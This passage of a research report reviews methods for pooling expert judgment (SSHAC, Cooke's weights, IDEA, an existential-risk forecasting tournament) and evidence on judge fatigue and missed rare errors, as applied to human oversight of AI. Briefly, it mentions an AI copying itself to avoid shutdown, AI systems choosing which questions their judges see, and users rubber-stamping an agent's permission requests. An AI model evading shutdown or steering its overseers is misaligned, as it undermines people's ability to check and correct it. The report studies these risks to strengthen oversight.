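This prevents one person from dominating, but the result then summarizes the field's opinion, including any error that most specialists share. A view that only one specialist in a hundred accepts may still be right. The committee also gives up independence on purpose. It argues that fully independent experts are virtually impossible to find, so the facilitator should make them equally dependent by giving them all the same evidence. This is likely to raise the correlation ρ in the formula for an averaged judgment. Unlike Delphi, which uses a fixed statistical score, the process relies on the facilitator's judgment, so the committee recommends that independent reviewers follow the project from the start.

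### Use of the process since 1997

The National Research Council endorsed what it considered the committee's most important message, that careful selection of experts and skilful facilitation improve a study. Both take a lot of time and many people. The full process took four years for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, and involved six teams of three experts on earthquake sources and seven people on ground motion. A study of four Swiss nuclear plants also took four years.

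In *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) reviewed the first 12 years of experience with the guidelines. They write that neither the guidelines nor practice had provided a way to measure whether a study has captured the views of the informed community. They also acknowledge that using several evaluators instead of one team does not necessarily produce a better answer, though it increases confidence that the study has covered the range of opinion.

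A cheaper version, Level 3, has since become widespread. A single team listens to the experts debate in workshops, then weighs the evidence itself. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, US plant operators used Level 3 to reassess the earthquake hazard at their sites, according to the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have also used the process. The guidelines now describe its aim as covering the "technically defensible interpretations" of the evidence, which shifts the emphasis from how many specialists accept an argument to how good it is. The method's spread shows that regulators find it useful, but damaging earthquakes are too rare at any one site to show whether the resulting probabilities are accurate.

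### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the main alternative, in which experts earn their weights by answering test questions. His classical model works as follows:

1. Analysts prepare test questions, also called seed questions, from the experts' field. The analysts know the answers and the experts do not.
2. For every test question and every real question, each expert gives three numbers, typically the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who gives 10, 20 and 50 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 10, an even chance that it is below 20, and a 5% chance that it is above 50.
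3. The analysts score each expert's statistical accuracy, by checking how often the true answers fell in each part of the expert's ranges.
4. They score informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and may give no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cutoff.
6. They use these weights to average the experts' distributions for the real questions.

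For example, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) asked experts test questions about past changes in food prices, then asked about future changes under different Brexit scenarios. Each expert answered confidentially, so nobody could follow a colleague's answers.

To score accuracy in step 3, the analysts sort the true answers into four groups: below the expert's 5% quantile, between 5% and 50%, between 50% and 95%, and above 95%. A well-calibrated expert should have 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers in these groups. The score is approximately the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analysts calculate 2n Σ s ln(s/p), where n is the number of questions, s is the share of answers in each group and p is the expected share, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

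The table shows three invented experts who each answer ten test questions.

| Expert | True answers in each group | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 84% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.4% |

Expert C claims to be 90% sure of each range, but only four of the ten ranges contain the true answer. C's ranges are twice as informative as A's, yet C has almost no influence because the accuracy score falls so steeply. With a cutoff of 0.05, C would have no influence. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) lists this ability to exclude poor performers as a feature of Cooke's model.

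### Overconfident experts and the value of weighting

Many real experts resemble C. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with 320 experts in total. About seven in ten experts scored below 0.05 for accuracy, usually because their ranges were too narrow. With ten test questions, an expert scores below 0.05 if only five of their 90% ranges contain the true answer. The questions came from the experts' own fields, so knowing a subject did not ensure that they could judge their own uncertainty about it.

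Cooke and Goossens compared three ways of pooling expert answers in 45 earlier cases: performance weights, equal weights, and relying on the best expert alone. Performance weights scored highest in 27 cases and beat equal weights in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens measured success with the same formula and test questions that had set the weights. This tends to favor performance weights, because they were tuned to those questions.

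In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke reduced this problem by setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and scoring the pooled answers on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of accuracy and informativeness. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in a thousand.

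The advantage came from narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative as those from equal weights but scored about three-quarters as high on statistical accuracy. A decision-maker who mainly wants to avoid surprises might therefore prefer equal weights, while one choosing between close options might accept some loss of accuracy for a narrower range. Williams and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite three studies in which equal weights did about as well as other schemes, or only slightly worse.

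Experts seem to differ in lasting skill, not only in luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) extended the data to 530 experts and reshuffled them at random into new panels. If luck explained the differences in performance, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones, but they did not.

### Choosing the test questions

Cooke's method relies on performance on the test questions carrying over to the real ones. Colson and Cooke's split of the questions does not test this, because the answers in both parts are known. An expert who predicts ordinary changes in food prices well may have no special insight into an unprecedented break with a trading partner. Seismologists face the same problem. They can write test questions about frequent small earthquakes, but the hazard may depend on a large one that nobody has recorded.

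The number of test questions matters too. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering exam questions. With five test questions per subject, the panel answered 85.9% correctly using Cooke's weights tailored to each subject, and 86.5% using one set of weights for all subjects. With 50 test questions per subject, the figures were 87.4% and 86.8%. Tailoring the weights to each subject can therefore reduce accuracy when the test is small. The gains were modest even though the test questions came from the same benchmark as the questions the panel had to answer.

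Similar test questions also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. An expert who failed to foresee a recession may give wrong answers to all ten questions about food prices during that recession. Cooke's accuracy score treats the questions as ten separate trials, so the expert can lose nearly all their weight through one mistake. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence. Weighting judges in an amplification scheme would be harder still, because AI systems may choose which questions the judges see.

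### The IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts first research a question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers without names and discuss their reasons, the evidence and the meaning of the question. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analysts average these, often with equal weights. The experts don't have to agree, and the analysts can use Cooke's weights if they have suitable test questions.

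Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol by asking 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, then scoring the predictions against the outcomes. Pooled judgments almost always did better than individual ones, and the discussion round improved both. Some of that improvement came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which a Delphi panel that sees only medians might never notice.

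These results are better evidence than a comparison of experts' confidence before and after discussion, because the researchers knew what had happened on the reef. But every group followed the protocol, so the test cannot show how much the second private estimate added compared with an ordinary discussion followed by a vote.

### Anchoring through question order and format

The order in which people receive information can anchor their answers, even when the information is the same. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little for the rest.

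Elicitors worry that experts who state a best guess first will stay too close to it when they set their limits. The IDEA protocol therefore asks for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then the best guess. The Brexit researchers listed their three estimates in the same order. In a fourth step, IDEA asks experts how confident they are that the true value lies between their limits, instead of telling them in advance to give an 80% or 90% range.

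Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested this format with 79 specialists in health and ecology across three studies. After adjustment to a common confidence level of 80%, the specialists' ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, so they were still overconfident. In the two studies that included a comparison, the extra step reduced overconfidence relative to asking for a range at a fixed confidence level, though the size of the reduction was uncertain. This is stronger evidence about format than Livermore's second elicitation, because the experts there also received new information.

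### Estimates of AI risk

Surveys of AI researchers show similar effects. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. But it did not reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation until 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

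The wording of the questions about catastrophe also mattered. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another group was asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. This narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so at least part of the difference probably comes from the wording. For the broader question, the mean was about 16%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

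Some researchers now use structured methods for more specific AI risks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues split cyberattacks into steps, asked a Delphi panel and language models acting as experts to estimate how AI might change each step, and combined the estimates by simulation. Such a panel is hard to test with Cooke's method, because past attacks mostly involved weaker AI systems. Forecasting tournaments can score people on near-term questions, but anyone who relies on those scores for distant or extreme risks also has to assume that the skill carries over.

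Shared errors can help a chain of yes-or-no steps, but they make a product of estimates less certain. Suppose an estimate is the product of five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. If all five errors come from the same misjudgment of what AI can do, the product is uncertain by a factor of 7.6.

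## Forecasting panels: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Cooke's test questions measure how well experts judge facts already on record. Forecasting tournaments apply a similar test to future events. Participants give probabilities, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Researchers call the best performers superforecasters, but most of their record comes from questions that resolved within two years.

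From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about much more distant events and offered them money for persuading one another. The 169 participants were split roughly evenly between the two groups. The 172 questions ranged from the price of hydrogen in 2024 to human extinction by 2100.

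Participants first made forecasts alone, as Delphi panellists do. They then discussed the questions in teams. Superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments, and everyone could revise their forecasts. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

Rewarding accuracy was harder. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned that ordinary tournaments suit questions about existential risk badly because feedback arrives slowly. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say, and the closest predictions score highest. If most of the panel shares an error, this method rewards participants for predicting it.

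Superforecasters scored better than experts, but according to a summary of the AI results by the institute and the researcher Rose Hadshar, their lead came from predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so their lead may reflect familiarity with each other more than accuracy.

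### Four months of argument

The table shows the groups' final median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
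| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

After four months of discussion, the experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. RAND's students had moved towards the median after a single round of feedback when estimating the number of telephones in Africa, but presumably few of them had strong views on that question. Most of the tournament's experts had considered its subjects before.

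Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence methodically. They think participants more likely looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they ran little risk of an embarrassing result. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The first pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who expects danger only from much more capable systems would give low forecasts for the next few years and high ones for 2100.

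Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had more practical explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details of the question in the meantime. The same participant thought others' notes seemed rushed. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

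Dropouts may also have affected the result. One commenter reported that 19% of the superforecasters left, compared with 51% of the experts. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Experts who formed their views in the same circles would provide less independent evidence than an equal number of unconnected experts.

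### Why sceptics and worriers disagree

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other properly. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. They read background material, argued online and held moderated video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

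The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worriers' median fell from 25% to 20%. Outside events caused some of even this small change, as GPT-4 had just appeared. Three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates said the reason was the response of governments and the public.

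Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side described them. The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worrier gave 88%.

The worriers and the sceptics disagreed about both what would happen and how soon, so part of their dispute about 2100 was about timing. The median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The worriers gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

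Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worriers gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others.

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own figures, learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier.

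A forecaster's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. This limits how likely they can think any such question is to change their forecast substantially. Someone who now says 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ever moving to 1%, and an even smaller chance to moving to 20%.

Both groups also regarded a change of mind among their own peers as a highly informative crux. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only after learning something new. That is a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, but it also means that agreement within a group partly reflects its members' trust in one another.

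### What forecasters expected of AI, and what happened

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute scored the forecasts on these questions and published the main results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on tests. Three were about MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

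| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030, so they were about ten and five years late.

A forecaster who gives an event a 25% chance is not wrong merely because it happens. Several such events all happening is stronger evidence of error, but how much stronger depends on whether they are related. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. But the same advances in AI lie behind all four. If the results were as closely related as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for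 the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The four misses could therefore reflect little more than one large misjudgment of the speed of AI progress.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon removal. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

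### A divided panel can share an error

The hydrogen forecasts show why the size of a disagreement is a poor guide to whether errors will cancel. The groups' medians were $3.50 and $4.50, so any weighted average of them would be far below the actual figure of $7.50. Medians of $7.00 and $8.00 would have been just as far apart, but their simple average would have been exactly right.

The same is true of a whole panel. In the formula for an averaged judgment, the expected variance among the judges' answers is σ²(1−ρ), which leaves out both the bias b and the shared part of the deviations, ρσ².

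In one hypothetical panel, the judges are unbiased and their errors are independent, with a variance σ² of 80. In another, σ² is 100, the errors correlate at 0.2 and every judge shares a bias of 8. The variance among judges is 80 in both panels, so the spread of their answers can't distinguish the two. As the panels grow, the squared error of the first panel's average falls towards zero, while the second's never falls below 84. Only comparison with known answers can reveal this difference. A developer who collects several answers to the same leaf question therefore can't take disagreement among the judges as a sign that their errors are independent.

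The format of a question could cause shared error. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, when the institute surveyed the public, asking for the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. An institute employee thought that the tournament's participants were less susceptible, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could have changed their estimates substantially.

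### The case for the superforecasters

Superforecasters earned their reputation on different questions. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes a contest run for US intelligence agencies, with questions on subjects such as conflict in the East China Sea and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, pooled its members' forecasts and was on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts. It did 60% better than the average of a control group of untrained people working alone, and 40% better than rival teams.

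Forecasters who update daily can respond to news, and forecasting tends to get easier as the outcome approaches. In a later contest that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The persuasion tournament's participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost three years before the Olympiad result. They could not revise their forecasts as AI improved, so their misses are weak evidence of how superforecasters would do on AI questions over a few months.

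Both groups also look better when scored on the wider set of questions than on the AI questions alone. Superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, and the median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The pooled forecasts may have done slightly better than assuming no change, but they did not beat extending the trend.

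These results don't settle who is right about extinction. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. But superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, which gives them a reason to raise their risk estimates, and a survey after the tournament suggests by how much. The superforecasters who answered it had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. They raised this to 1% when asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. On the same assumption, the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

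## Fatigue: parole rulings in Israel and searches for rare errors

Most of the failures described so far arise when people see one another's answers or when somebody pools them. A judge who works alone may also get worse after making many decisions in a row, and an amplification scheme needs a great many. The best-known evidence for this comes from Israeli parole boards, but better evidence comes from searches for rare things, such as weapons in luggage.

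### Parole rulings before and after a break

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges. Each judge heard 14 to 35 requests a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end. The share returned to about 65% after the break. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments and plans for rehabilitation.

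Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then take the easier option of leaving prisoners where they are. Refusals did seem easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. But the researchers didn't measure fatigue or mood, and they couldn't separate the effect of food from that of rest because the judges ate during every break.

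The argument also requires cases heard late in a session to have been no weaker than those heard early. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), the legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski called the finding too neat to be plausible and suspected that the judges had arranged their cases in a particular order without the researchers realising. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

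Later that year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and heard a different account. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Judges might also try to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016) notes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

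### A judge who never tires

Glöckner also showed that sensible planning could produce much of the pattern even if judges never got tired. Suppose a judge wants to stop at a certain time and can roughly guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the amount of paperwork. In his simulation, when five minutes remain, only 12% of the cases that would end in a favourable ruling still fit into the session, compared with 46% of those that would end in refusal. Since 36% of all requests succeed, the success rate among the cases that fit is about 13%. The longer cases wait until after the break, which raises the success rate at the start of the next session.

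Danziger and colleagues wrote that judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, which would make such planning difficult. The pattern disappeared when Glöckner simulated judges with no foresight. A smaller drop, of roughly 15%, returned when he made each ruling slightly more likely to match the one before and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their graph. His simulation shows that planning could explain much of the decline, but not that these judges planned this way.

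Two of the original researchers later tested these objections on new data from the same setting. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The share of successful requests fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session, a much smaller decline than in the first study. If judges were postponing long cases, cases at the start of a session should have taken noticeably longer than later ones, but they did not. The decline was smaller but remained when the researchers left out either the first three or the last three cases.

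Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners with lawyers tended to be heard earlier. In the new data, prisoners in the first three places were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference in parole rates of only about three points, so lawyers explain little of the decline.

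The new data make it more likely that a prisoner's place in the queue mattered, but they don't come from an independent team. The two papers also differ on how cases were ordered. In the first, the order depended mostly on when lawyers arrived, while in the second, officials reported that the prison service set it at random. Not all judges become harsher as the day goes on, since Meier and colleagues cite a study of asylum judges who were less likely to grant applications they heard earlier in the day.

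### Large tests of ego depletion

The popular explanation for the parole rulings is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a mental resource that runs down with use. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control while another does an easier version. Both groups then do a second task, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis coordinated the first large replication in 2016. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues reported a second in 2021 in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, and *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect* describes a third. In all three, the researchers registered their plans before collecting data. The table gives the effect size d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals.

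| Project | Laboratories | Participants | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and Chatzisarantis | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |

Only the third result was statistically significant. Glöckner calculates that a fall in successful requests from 65% to 5% corresponds to a d of 1.96. By the same conversion, a d of 0.10 would lower the success rate from 65% to about 61%.

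Defenders of the theory object that the experiments may not have depleted anyone. The 2016 project asked participants to find the letter e under complicated rules. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that participants in the original version first got into the habit of crossing out every e and then had to override it, which is a harder test of self-control. But according to *Developing an open science 'mindset'*, a first-hand account of the project, the theory's original proponents had supported the organisers' protocol. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, also reject the second project as a test of the theory.

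Even if these objections are right, the theory still lacks good evidence for an effect anywhere near as large as the one in the parole study. However, a whole working day could tire people more than a laboratory task does.

### Swedish nurses on the telephone

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested for decision fatigue in 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. A nurse listens to each caller and rates the urgency of the problem on a five-point scale. The work is similar to rating AI outputs in that nurses make one judgment after another, each requiring some expertise and usually taking less than ten minutes.

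The researchers expected tired nurses to fall back on the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint, or to choose a higher one to be safe. Their best comparison came from early afternoon, when two shifts overlapped and took calls from the same pool of patients. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and handled four. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks.

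Neither comparison showed the expected changes. In all the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as under the researchers' prediction. An earlier set of calls had shown a pattern over the day that looked like fatigue, but Andersson and colleagues distrusted it because different kinds of patients may call at different times.

This is stronger evidence than the parole study because the researchers fixed their hypotheses and exclusions in advance, and chance largely decided which nurse took which call. However, they measured which ratings the nurses chose, not whether they were correct. A tired nurse who overlooked an unusual symptom might still give a typical rating.

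### Vigilance decline

People do get worse at watching for rare signals over time. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, then got only slightly worse over the following hour. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest stayed close to their initial level. Psychologists call this loss of attention the vigilance decrement.

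It is less clear how much fatigue matters in work that people do at their own pace. In England, two readers independently examine each breast-screening X-ray, typically in batches of about 35 women. If both go through a batch in the same order and their attention fades, they will both read the same women's X-rays least attentively. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested reversing the second reader's order in a randomised trial of almost 1.2 million women. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the same order.

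Reversing the order should have made the two readers less likely to lapse on the same cases, so the result suggests that such lapses caused few missed cancers in batches of this size. It doesn't show that readers would stay alert through a much longer batch.

### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss more targets when the targets are rare, whether or not the searchers are tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

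Haste may explain some of the extra misses when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of these misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that people had got used to pressing "no" and did so before they could stop themselves. But in later experiments with harder images, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

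In further experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people see rare targets as well as common ones but demand more evidence before reporting them. This can be reasonable. Suppose a searcher's suspicion of each image follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 for images without a target and 3 for images with one. If half of the images contain a target, the searcher makes the fewest errors by reporting everything above 1.5. If only one in a hundred does, the best cut-off rises to about 3.03. The table shows the results for 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a target.

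| Cut-off | Missed targets | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| 3.03 | 51 | 12 | 63 |

With the higher cut-off, the perfectly rested searcher in this example makes less than a tenth as many errors but misses half of the targets. This is a good trade if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, but a very bad one if the target is a bomb.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 X-rays showing breast cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later examined the same X-rays in a session where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%. They may have been more careful because they knew they were in a study, so rarity might not explain the whole difference.

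In a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003), radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly when the share of abnormal chest X-rays varied between 2% and 28%. But the study measured accuracy across all possible cut-offs, so it would not detect a change in how much evidence the radiologists required before reporting a problem.

Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy on 125 newly trained American airport screeners. The screeners first searched simulated bags in which threats were rare, without feedback. They then searched a set in which half the bags contained a threat, with feedback on every answer. When threats became rare again, the screeners detected more of them than at the start. The experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show how often screeners would need to repeat this training.

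### Drop-out between Delphi rounds

Some tired people stop answering. A Delphi panel needs the same people in every round, and if those who disagree drop out, the rest can appear to have reached a consensus. In their 1999 review, Rowe and Wright cite a study by Bardecki (1984) in which panellists with more extreme views were more likely to drop out. Rowe and Wright add that Bardecki did not describe the study fully, so it is weak evidence of how often dissenters leave.

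Drop-out does not always affect the outcome. Boel and colleagues (2021) compared inviting everyone to each round of a medical Delphi survey with inviting only those who had answered the previous round. The final results were comparable.

Organisers can calculate how much drop-out could change a panel's result. Suppose 30 of 100 panellists leave and 80% of the remaining 70 say yes. That is 56 people, so the share saying yes in the whole panel could be anywhere from 56%, if all the leavers would have said no, to 86%, if they would all have said yes. The leavers' first-round answers can narrow this range, although some leavers might have changed their minds.

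### People who rate AI outputs

There is little direct evidence on fatigue among people who rate AI outputs. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied a related job, labeling social media posts for training data, and found that the labels depended partly on the order in which people saw the posts. Fatigue could cause this, but so could comparison with earlier posts, since a mild insult may seem harmless after a vicious one.

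In 2025, Anthropic described "approval fatigue" among programmers who use its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for permission so often that users might stop paying attention to what they were approving. The company responded by confining the agent to a restricted environment where it could do more without asking, which cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. That figure does not measure whether users examined the remaining requests more carefully.

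### What short tasks would change

An amplification scheme that gives each person a short, separate task should limit vigilance decline if people rest between tasks. Someone who does twenty 15-minute tasks in a row still works for five hours. Short tasks also make drop-out less disruptive than in a Delphi panel, because another person can take the next question. But the people who keep volunteering may still be unrepresentative of those who started.

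Short tasks would not remove the low-prevalence effect, which depends on how often judges expect to find an error. A judge who has checked hundreds of correct answers will probably expect the next one to be correct too, even when rested. Spreading the work over more people would give each less experience of how rare errors are, but they could still learn this from instructions or the AI system's reputation. Adding judges would not help much either if they all demanded too much evidence before reporting an error.

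Developers could instead plant known errors among the answers and tell judges afterwards which ones they missed. Airport X-ray systems similarly insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags. If one real answer in a hundred is wrong, adding ten wrong answers to every hundred real ones raises the share of errors to 10%. The planted errors would have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult when developers do not know what mistakes the AI system makes.

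If judges of written answers missed errors at the same rates as the people searching for tools, they would miss a larger share of errors as AI systems improved. In 10,000 answers, they would miss 160 of the 1,000 errors from a system that was wrong 10% of the time, and 30 of the 100 errors from one that was wrong 1% of the time. The better system would make a tenth as many errors, but the judges would miss about a fifth as many.

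## Human trials of divided reasoning: Ought's relays and OpenAI's debates

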